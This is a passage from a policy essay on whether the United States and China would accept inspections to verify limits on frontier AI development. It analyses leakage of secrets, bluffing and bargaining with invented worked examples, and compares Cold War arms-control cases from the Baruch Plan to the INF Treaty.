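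The leader would also benefit from a calmer rival, but inspection can only partly calm one. Patell and Guest list three claims that a rival may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive lead, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to destroy its adversaries. These doubts help keep a rival from taking desperate measures. Inspection would mainly affect the second doubt. If inspectors found that the United States was not on course for a decisive lead, they would strengthen a doubt that already restrains China, but finding that it was would remove that doubt.

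Inspectors could say very little about a government's intentions. Patell and Guest explain that what a government does now, while others can still resist it, is weak evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. Governments also change, and a leadership that means no harm today may think differently when domination looks achievable. So inspectors would have to keep coming back, and the calm would last only as long as they found nothing alarming.

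Inspections would also have to cover companies as well as government sites to reassure people who regard a company's abilities as the state's. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

Finally, a verified limit might allow the leader to slow down without losing its place. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety work, and governments hesitate to regulate them. If Washington knew that China was also keeping to the limit, American companies could spend longer on safety. But some limits would help the laggard catch up, so the leader might still lose its place.

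### The laggard's shortages

An inspection could show whether American export controls on advanced chips are holding Chinese developers back, a question Beijing may prefer to leave open. Anthropic observes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, probably hoping to influence Washington, whereas executives at Chinese AI companies complain that they can't get enough chips. One called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in choosing such quotations. If inspectors confirmed what the executives say, Washington would have a strong case for keeping the controls. The case would be weaker if they confirmed the 3 percent gap reported in China Daily.

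A score would show Washington that China was behind. A detailed inspection would also show why, which is more dangerous. Ahmed names export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation as the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Much of what keeps those laboratories close to the frontier is a way round one of these pressures, and ordinary verification methods would expose it:

- **Chips.** Anyone who counts the chips in a data centre sees what kind they are. Inspectors would find out how many are American models that nobody was allowed to sell to China, and serial numbers might lead investigators to the sellers. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China.
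- **Foreign data centres.** Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Existing controls don't prevent this, because they cover selling chips and not using them from a distance. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, and by May the Senate had not passed the bill. To account fully for its companies' training runs, Beijing would have to name the sites.
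- **Other people's models.** Inspectors who re-ran samples of a training job might find answers from American models in the data. The company's denials of distillation would then be worthless.

An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes American policy as a search for control points at every stage of China's frontier AI production, including chip design and manufacture, software tools, specialised memory and model training. Someone who sees the policy that way would expect the United States to impose new controls wherever an inspector recorded a shortage.

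Inspection would probably hurt the laggard sooner than the leader. A Chinese company that learned an American training method would still need chips and months of work to benefit from it, while the US government could tighten a control as soon as it knew what to target. But inspectors would mostly add information about smuggled chips and foreign contracts, since satellites already show the large sites.

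### What the laggard would get in return

The laggard mainly gains early warning. If the United States had to declare its largest training runs, Beijing would hear about an attempt to break away before it succeeded. Daley thinks a prospective laggard may welcome such a scheme for this reason. He adds that inspectors who detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide information rather than a warning.

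The laggard must also be able to act on the warning. China couldn't match a much larger American run with a fraction of the computing power, but it could repair its networks before a new hacking model arrived, or insist on talks. How long it would have is uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. Quarterly inspections would be too infrequent to help in that case.

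A limit on the leader would also give the laggard time to build up its own chip industry. Without one, China may fall further behind. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output of computing power would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China would find a verified limit much more attractive if it believed these figures than if it expected its factories to catch up soon.

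The leader's most obvious offer is access to technology. The reward for compliance in Coe and Vaynman's model could here be chips or access to American data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would both inspect and promote shared access to the benefits of AI. Inspection could make chip sales safer by letting the seller check where its chips are, which would give it less reason to refuse. But Washington can stop future sales more easily than it can recover chips already in China, so it would be rewarding China early for compliance that came later.

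### What a bluff is worth

Many of these gains and losses depend on what the other side believed before the inspection. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose Washington knows how long its lead is, but Beijing thinks 4 months and 16 months are equally likely. In negotiations, Beijing concedes 3 points for each month of lead it expects. Without an inspection, it expects a 10-month lead and concedes 30 points. If inspectors reveal the true lead, it concedes 12 points for a 4-month lead and 48 for a 16-month lead. Inspection therefore loses Washington 18 points if its lead is 4 months and gains it 18 if its lead is 16 months, though the harm from leaked information could outweigh that gain.

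On average nothing changes, because half of 12 plus half of 48 is 30. A government that didn't know how long its lead was would therefore have no bargaining reason to refuse inspection, and might agree more readily than one that already knew its lead was short. This may matter for the US government, which doesn't necessarily know what its own companies are holding back.

If inspections leaked nothing, a leader only 4 months ahead could not hide its short lead for long. A leader 16 months ahead would invite inspectors in and collect its 48 points. Beijing would then conclude that any leader who refused was only 4 months ahead, and would concede 12 points. The weaker leader would lose its 18 points whether or not it accepted inspection.

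Leakage can help the weaker leader hide its short lead by giving the stronger leader a reason to refuse inspection too. If an inspection would leak secrets worth 25 points to either kind of leader, the stronger one would get 48 − 25 = 23 by accepting, less than the 30 it can get by refusing. Both kinds then refuse, so Beijing learns nothing from a refusal. But another outcome is possible. If Beijing already treats every refusal as proof of a short lead, the stronger leader would get only 12 by refusing, so it accepts. For any leakage loss between 18 and 36 points, the result depends on how the rival interprets a refusal. Above 36, both kinds of leader refuse.

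The example assumes that proving a long lead can only win concessions. If proving a 16-month lead also created a one-in-five chance of sabotage, and the leader would lose 90 points if sabotaged, the expected loss would cancel the entire gain of 18.

The same reasoning applies to a laggard that is weaker than people think. Suppose Washington believes China is equally likely to be 4 or 16 months behind, and gives a closer rival better terms, worth 60 points minus 3 for each month of the expected gap. A laggard that admits no inspectors gets 30 points, because the expected gap is 10 months. One that admits them gets 12 if they find a 16-month gap and 48 if they find a 4-month gap.

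| Gap that inspectors find | Change for the leader | Change for the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −18 | +18 |
| 16 months | +18 | −18 |

Whatever gap the inspectors found, one of the two governments would have done better without the inspection. This is a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with cheating or stolen methods. Better technology for protecting secrets wouldn't remove it as long as the inspectors reported the size of the gap.

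Navies can benefit from looking strong. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, borrows an example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships hid their missiles in silos inside the hull. The American design was far better, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable, and in peacetime few observers could tell which was better. Holmes thinks that China's new destroyers may benefit from the same uncertainty. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that a crisis could teach Russian policymakers to value American uncertainty about Russia's nuclear arsenal.

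AI companies sometimes give up the chance to bluff about their models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Within two weeks it published the weights, so that anyone could test the claim. American and British government testers gave the model low marks on cyber tasks, which undercut the claim. Moonshot presumably cared more about attracting users than about being overrated, as companies that sell products usually do. Governments have more to gain from an unreleased model or a secret programme that nobody can test.

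Some states would rather look weak. Arnold thinks it would be rational for China to understate its progress to avoid sabotage and win the race unnoticed. Inspection would end that pretence as well. Whether a state wants to seem strong or harmless depends on whether it expects its rival to respond to strength with concessions or an attack. The United States and China may not know which response to expect from each other.

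### When showing a strength pays

Governments face a version of this choice whenever they have a secret weapon. They have to reveal it to deter a rival, but it may stop working once the rival knows about it. Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal such a weapon when they could replace the capability and when the rival would struggle to counter it.

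*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, can lose much of their value once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret because the Soviet navy could respond by building quieter ones. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States also had a programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military communications. Washington had good reason to keep it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

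To prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed in 1983 that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. The eavesdropping was useful but not unique, and Soviet air defence was a large, slow organisation that would have found it expensive to change all its procedures.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Green and Long studied only the submarine case at length, and the evidence on secret programmes is patchy, but the test is sensible and fits AI well.

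The leader in *computing power* could let inspectors count its chips and lose little. Knowing that the United States has several times as many chips doesn't help China to neutralise them, and China would need years to build more. For the laggard, the same count would reveal a weakness.

*Training methods* are mostly unsafe to reveal, because a rival that learns them can use them. Some are worth less than their owners think, since other laboratories will find them within months. Secrecy may matter more to the laggard than to the leader. If DeepSeek has a cheaper way to train models, an American company that learned it could use it on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

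*Knowledge of software flaws* fails in the same way as CANOPY WING, because the other side can repair the flaws once it learns of them. Anthropic showed what Mythos could do but kept control of the model. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described this as telling the world what the model can do while refusing to let it do it. The announcement made the model less useful to anyone who wanted to attack with it, because defenders went to work at once. With the model's help, developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

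A developer can reveal an unreleased model's test scores without giving a rival much to copy, because the scores don't show how the developer achieved them. But they do prove that the results are possible, which may be enough to make the rival try harder.

*Automated AI research* is the most awkward case. A laboratory whose AI agents did most of its research would keep much of the benefit after a rival found out, because the rival would still need comparable agents and the chips to run them. But the rival could also resort to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully automated research in a rival state as something that would clearly justify it. The leader would have to weigh that threat against the respect the capability might earn.

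Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can also reveal just enough to make its rival waste money on countermeasures to something it only half understands. Jensen finds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states reveal secret weapons in a crisis partly to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A laggard in AI might be tempted to do the same.

In all these cases, the owner of the secret decides what to show and when, but it gives up part of that control under an inspection agreement. A government might be willing to publish a score or display a data centre but still refuse inspectors, because they choose some of their own questions and may notice things it didn't mean to show.

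### Objecting to the inspectors or to the limit

A side may refuse verification for reasons that have nothing to do with inspectors. Weisiger argues that in nuclear arms control, both sides have to want a deal before it matters how to check it, and in 2024 he doubted that they did. Each government also fears that if it looks eager, the other will demand concessions on other issues.

One way to separate the two kinds of objection is to ask whether a party would accept an inspection that leaked nothing and reported only whether a site was following the rules. A party that would still refuse is objecting to the limit itself.

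| Objection | Would the perfect inspection answer it? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors will take the leader's methods | Yes |
| Inspectors will map the laggard's shortages | Yes |
| The inspection will expose a bluff, in either direction | Mostly, since it doesn't report the size of the gap |
| A visible lead will provoke a crash programme or sabotage | Mostly, for the same reason |
| The leader will lose surprise | Partly, because a limit itself forbids some surprises |
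| The limit will keep the laggard in second place | No |
| The limit will let the laggard catch up | No |

Such an inspection would also remove some of the gains. The leader would see less of its rival's hidden work, and a side that was stronger than people thought would get no credit for it.

The laggard's strongest argument against a limit is that it would freeze the laggard in second place. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China is second and trailing substantially, and that the United States wants to keep its lead. A limit proposed by his government naturally looks like a way to keep that lead. If AI turns out to decide military and economic power, second place could mean lasting subordination, and perfect inspectors would only make that subordination more secure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations'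 *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Beijing is much less likely to accept limits on its AI development than a narrow promise about nuclear weapons.

How strong the objection is depends on what would happen without a limit. With a gap of seven months today, a laggard that expects to cut it to two would give up a five-month gain by accepting a freeze. But if the gap would otherwise grow to 18 months, the middle of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hopes to "lock in" by 2028, a freeze would keep the laggard from falling another 11 months behind. Anthropic's range assumes that Washington acts against smuggling and distillation, so it is more a goal than a forecast. A pessimistic laggard should still welcome a freeze, but it can't easily say so, because that would reveal its pessimism and get it worse terms. Confident and pessimistic governments are therefore both likely to complain publicly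 about being held in second place.

Limits other than a freeze could favor either side. A cap on each country's total chips would preserve the American advantage in computing power. The ceiling on single training runs that Finke discusses would remove much of the benefit of that advantage if both countries could reach it, because the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train a bigger model. It could still use them to run more experiments, which Anthropic argues are how laboratories find better algorithms. But the laggard would be competing where it is closest to the leader, so the leader would have the stronger reason to object.

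A laggard may tolerate second place for three years even if it would never accept it permanently. Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Finke also warns that developers who expected a limit to expire would spend the last part of the period preparing to race, and the side with more chips would be better prepared.

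Governments don't always state their real objections, and may cite technical doubts about verification instead. Daley warns that opponents of a limit can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can never be verified, and that some of their demands will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Some doubts will be genuine. An offer that met a government's stated concerns about secrecy would help distinguish genuine doubts from pretexts, since a government worried only about its secrets would have a reason to accept it.

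## In the Cold War, did the side ahead or the side behind resist inspection?

The United States usually proposed inspections during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union, which was behind for most of that time, usually refused them. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, and for two decades afterwards it had far fewer weapons that could reach its rival. This record is weaker evidence than it seems that laggards refuse inspection and leaders don't, because a government that proposes inspections may not want them. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have thought unsafe at home, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad for it.

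In 1951, long before the two sides had agreed to any inspections, the CIA tried to estimate which would learn more from inspecting the other's forces. It expected the United States to learn more about general matters, such as the state of the economy and military equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. But it thought Soviet inspectors would "gain heavily" in atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was then weak. The United States was the leader, and the agency recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, although it knew the limits would make Soviet cheating easier to hide.

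### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed inspection. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June in a speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

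The order of steps in the Baruch Plan put the laggard at a disadvantage. Baruch wanted the international authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information about its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then have abandoned the process without losing much, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto".

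Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violators in their own courts, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the United States was rapidly demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

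Moscow publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, but Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that both were willing to offer some inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned Molotov in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

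Stalin probably didn't want a deal. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Even inspectors who leaked nothing would not have changed that, because Stalin objected to the limit itself.

The Soviet Union also had reasons to keep foreigners out. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the Soviet leadership considered Western ignorance of conditions in the country a great asset in foreign policy. The Second World War had wrecked Soviet industry, and a truer picture might have encouraged Washington to press harder. Ulam inferred this motive from how tightly Moscow restricted travel, but later Soviet accounts of other cases support him.

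Americans disliked the idea of inspectors too. The advisers whose report Baruch adapted thought a system based on inspection alone would require many foreign officials, whose presence would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". They proposed international ownership partly to reduce the need for inspection.

On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto stopped the plan in the Security Council. Wartime American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from the three or four years predicted by the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant to the 20 years that General Leslie Groves thought likely. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

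### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. By then both had nuclear weapons, but the United States had many more, and more bombers to carry them.

Nikita Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's proposal for aerial inspection over drinks that evening. He said that overflights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the intelligence services already had, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Eisenhower later told his advisers that Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and mainly propaganda, and had pressed a Soviet inspection plan from that May. Eisenhower recalled answering that he would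 accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

The Soviet plan would have put inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields, where they could see an army gathering for a surprise attack but very little else. Moscow would accept inspectors at places it chose, but not aerial photography of the whole country. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both plans, against Soviet opposition, according to a US government chronology republished by ICAAD. Premier Nikolai Bulganin refused aerial inspection again in February 1956.

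Moscow said the flights would be used for spying. Khrushchev's son Sergei gives another reason in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, where he writes that "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide". His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike first if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had handed out a brochure of photographs taken from six miles up, including one of a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. The brochure convinced Khrushchev that he must keep American planes out.

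This is a son's recollection, published decades later, but it fits what Khrushchev told Eisenhower at the time. Confirming fragmentary information would have been harmless if the Soviet Union had been as strong as Americans feared. The remark also fits an ordinary worry about revealing targets. The two motives are hard to separate because the same photographs would have shown both where the Soviet bombers were and how few there were.

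The United States took the photographs anyway, and its first U-2 spy plane crossed the Soviet border on 4 July 1956, too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach. The Soviet government sent a protest note to show that its radar had seen the aircraft. But Sergei Khrushchev recalls that his father, Nikita, was reluctant to complain because he thought the Americans would enjoy hearing that he couldn't stop the flights, and Nikita said nothing about them when he visited Eisenhower in 1959. Soviet forces finally shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, on what would have been the 24th mission.

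### The missile bluff, 1957–1961

After launching Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Soviet Union encouraged the world to think it was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out like sausages, but as late as 1961 the country had only a handful of launch pads for them. The magazine that published his son's later account called the Soviet superpower it described "a carefully maintained illusion".

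The Soviet refusal of Open Skies had made the bluff possible. From 1958 Khrushchev used his supposed strength to press the Western powers to leave Berlin, and in 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the need to close a "missile gap". Uncertainty helped Khrushchev to bluff, but it also worked against him, because American fear of the gap helped to justify a large missile programme. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights, which had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

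Satellites ended the Soviet bluff about missile strength. After Open Skies failed, the United States and the Soviet Union developed reconnaissance satellites "separately and in secret", according to UC Santa Barbara's *The Cold War Setting*. An American satellite returned its first film from space in August 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25. On 21 October Deputy Secretary of Defence Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders that even after a Soviet first strike, the United States could retaliate with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

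Gilpatric disclosed the nuclear balance without disclosing the satellites, which stayed officially secret for decades. Having its bluff exposed was dangerous for the Soviet Union, the laggard. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to quickly remedy an imbalance that was now public.

Nobody had to set foot in the Soviet Union to expose its weakness, so refusing inspectors had bought Khrushchev only about four years.

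### Three inspections or seven, 1963

A ban on nuclear tests was harder to verify, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Somebody had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union rejected American proposals for a test ban with inspections in 1957. It later accepted that extra information might be necessary, but argued that visits should be voluntary and that compulsory ones would be espionage.

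By early 1963 the two governments were arguing mainly over the number of on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven, although they also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

Seismology alone couldn't settle how many inspections were needed to deter cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test 28 percent of the time, and seven would do so 55 percent of the time. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better with either number. Whether a one-in-two chance of exposure would deter a cheat, and a one-in-four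 chance would not, depends on the cheat's tolerance for risk and the likely punishment.

Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but Daley notes that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a secret test would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences of being caught.

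Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which attributed Moscow's wish for fewer visits mainly to a military concern that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. A secondary reason, according to the paper, was that the Soviet leadership objected to any authority on its soil that it didn't control.

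An inspection that reveals targets does more damage to the side with fewer weapons. If an inspector happens to learn where one launcher is, a state with 20 launchers has exposed a twentieth of its force, while a state with 1,000 has exposed a thousandth. A laggard may therefore have a larger m, the leakage rate in the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, simply because it is behind.

The treaty both governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without the other's help. It left out underground tests. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing a shared monitoring system, and negotiators used the group's ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

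Moscow did not oppose inspection on principle. In 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's stations in Antarctica, where they would see no Soviet missiles. That year it also told the UN that states had to give inspectors access to military sites, but warned that inspectors might exploit what they learned while countries were still armed. It proposed widening inspection as countries disarmed.

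### From the Freeze to SALT I, 1964–1972

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' long-range missiles, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current numbers, with extensive inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, as usual, but Coe and Vaynman note that it also objected to the freeze itself, because it had fewer weapons and would have been kept behind.

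At one stage of these talks, Moscow proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them, presumably to catch American cheating. The United States, which was ahead, had publicly offered inspections but did not want the Soviets to accept. A senior American official told the journalist John Newhouse that mutual inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials worried that inspectors might learn how American warheads worked, along with the devices that helped them get past missile defences. They decided that opening American production plants was not in the national interest, but also that they couldn't check Soviet compliance without visits to Soviet plants.

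Eight years later the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I), a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms. The United States no longer insisted on inspectors, because satellites could now count Soviet launchers. Satellites couldn't see the missiles inside, so negotiators limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles themselves.

Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, and they are probably right that no agreement would have been possible without them. But the Soviet Union had also caught up. By 1972 it had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental launchers, including those under construction, and the United States had 1,054. A freeze would have kept Moscow behind in 1964, but now it kept Moscow ahead in launchers, though the Americans had more bombers and were fitting several warheads to each missile. Satellites removed the need for inspectors and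 Soviet construction removed the laggard's objection to the limit, so comparing 1964 with 1972 can't show which mattered more.

### The INF Treaty, 1987

Both sides changed their minds about inspectors during the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The resulting INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet SS-20s could hit targets across Europe. American Pershing 2s could reach Moscow with almost no warning, which gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis.

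Each side was ahead in some respects. The Soviet Union had more of the missiles banned by the 1987 INF Treaty and eventually destroyed about 1,850 of them, while the United States destroyed about 850. The United States led in much of the other technology that inspectors might come across, including stealth aircraft and radar.

Satellites were not enough this time because crews could move the SS-20's launcher at night and hide it, unlike a fixed silo. The United States therefore asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site that might be involved in making or storing the missiles. Soviet negotiators replied that inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it, so inspectors who examined every missile leaving the factory would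 learn how the SS-25 worked and how many there were.

As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to see the factory where Kellogg's made the cereal. Even outside experts who usually supported arms control disliked having Soviet inspectors in the most sensitive American weapons plants. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether.

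Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoirs that accepting the same monitoring as the Soviets began to look like "a very expensive trade off". Less than a month before the signing, the final arguments were about verification, and the Americans were still trying to keep some of their sites off the list.

Moscow had meanwhile moved toward accepting inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Oleg Grinevsky, one of Mikhail Gorbachev's security advisers, argued that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would give the Soviet Union useful information about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would find the Soviet divisions there weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was telling military leaders that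 the American demands were "harmless enough". He later wrote that the resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide Soviet "weaknesses and inadequacies".

Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a change in how much harm the Soviets expected from leaked information. Inspectors might embarrass the Soviet military, but they would hardly change the balance of power. Gorbachev might even benefit, since inspections would show him more of what his own military and arms industry were doing.

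By April 1987 Gorbachev was offering the US secretary of state, George Shultz, very intrusive inspections. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at a factory's gates, while the Soviets would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs, but Soviet papers from the preparations for the October 1986 Reykjavik summit show that officials were seriously considering inspections of missile factories.

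American engineers found a way to check the factory's output from the gate. In late 1983 the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ideas on monitoring factory exits, and the laboratory later built a full-scale demonstration site. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes, so a kind of X-ray sensor measured the second stage as each missile left the factory in its canister. Inspectors learned whether the missile was banned, but almost nothing else about it.

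The treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one factory on each side. Inspectors could also count declared missiles, watch them being destroyed, confirm that sites had closed, and visit some places at short notice. Both governments understood that the system could miss some violations. The Soviets watched the sensor closely and later accused the Americans of recording images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

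The sensor explains the terms of the deal better than it explains why Moscow changed its position. The Politburo had overruled its generals by August 1986, when the engineers were only beginning to work on specific designs. Gorbachev already wanted an agreement, and the sensor made it easier for both militaries to accept one.

### Rank or leakage?

| Case | Who was ahead | Who resisted inspection | Main fear | Outcome |
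|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with the only bombs | Soviet Union, though it offered a version it could veto | A lasting American monopoly | No deal |
| Open Skies, 1955 | United States | Soviet Union | Showing targets and weakness | U-2 flights, then satellites |
| Missile bluff, 1957–61 | United States | Soviet Union, by keeping the country closed | Exposure of the bluff | Satellites exposed it |
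| Test ban, 1963 | United States | Soviet Union, beyond three visits a year | Spying on targets | Ban without underground tests |
| Freeze, 1964 | United States | Soviet Union in public, United States in private | Staying behind; loss of warhead secrets | No deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | Roughly level | No inspectors needed | – | Limits that satellites could check |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union in numbers, United States in technology | Soviet Union at first, then United States | Loss of secrets; Soviet embarrassment | Narrow inspections |

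The risk that inspectors will learn a country's secrets predicts refusal better than whether that country is ahead or behind. The United States, though ahead, also resisted inspectors whenever it had to take its own offers seriously, in 1964 and again in 1987. In 1984, when Washington was drafting a ban on chemical weapons, the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed a rule that would have let foreign inspectors demand entry to sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons. In the 1990s the United States was clearly the stronger power, but it passed up the chance to inspect Russian biological facilities, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

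Rank can't explain the timing of the Soviet reversal either. The Soviet economy was falling further behind in 1986, so if rank determined openness, Moscow should have become more secretive. Moscow also accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they could learn little, while refusing them at home.

A state's rank predicts whether it will refuse a limit on weapons better than whether it will refuse inspection. Stalin would not accept a plan that stopped him from building a bomb, and Khrushchev would not accept a freeze while he had fewer missiles. Leaks from inspection also do more harm to a state that is behind, because losing any of its few weapons would hurt it more, so rank and fear of leaks overlap as explanations.

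Nobody measured leakage, and historians mostly infer it from what officials said while refusing inspection. This makes it hard to disprove the theory that fear of leakage caused the refusals. The INF case suggests that the fear was sometimes mistaken or self-serving, since the generals who warned about military secrets were also protecting their reputations.

### Other explanations

Domestic politics is the traditional explanation for the failure of arms control. The Senate debate over SALT II, the 1979 follow-up agreement, was largely about whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. Hawks wanted closer inspection than Moscow would allow, and doves would settle for less. Coe and Vaynman reply that this dispute mattered only because inspections could also expose military secrets. Had inspections been harmless, the two governments could have adopted whatever measures satisfied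 even the most suspicious senators.

That reply works for the United States but doesn't fully explain the Soviet reversal. The physical risks of a visit to a Soviet division were much the same in 1986 as in 1980, but by 1986 the political leaders had decided that the army's embarrassment was not their problem and might even help them. Domestic politics can determine whether a government treats one institution's losses as a threat to national security.

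Governments may also use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes this aim from disarmament and stability, and argues that governments often pursue several aims at once. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States used naval treaties to hold Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten of theirs. If Washington's proposals had the same purpose, Moscow had good reason to refuse them regardless of how the inspections would work. The Baruch Plan and the Freeze both fit this explanation.

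Coe and Vaynman object that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it more cheaply through a deal. They assume that the laggard would have stayed behind without a deal. But Soviet leaders expected to catch up, and the Soviet Union did, testing its own atomic bomb in 1949 and closing the gap in launchers by the early 1970s.

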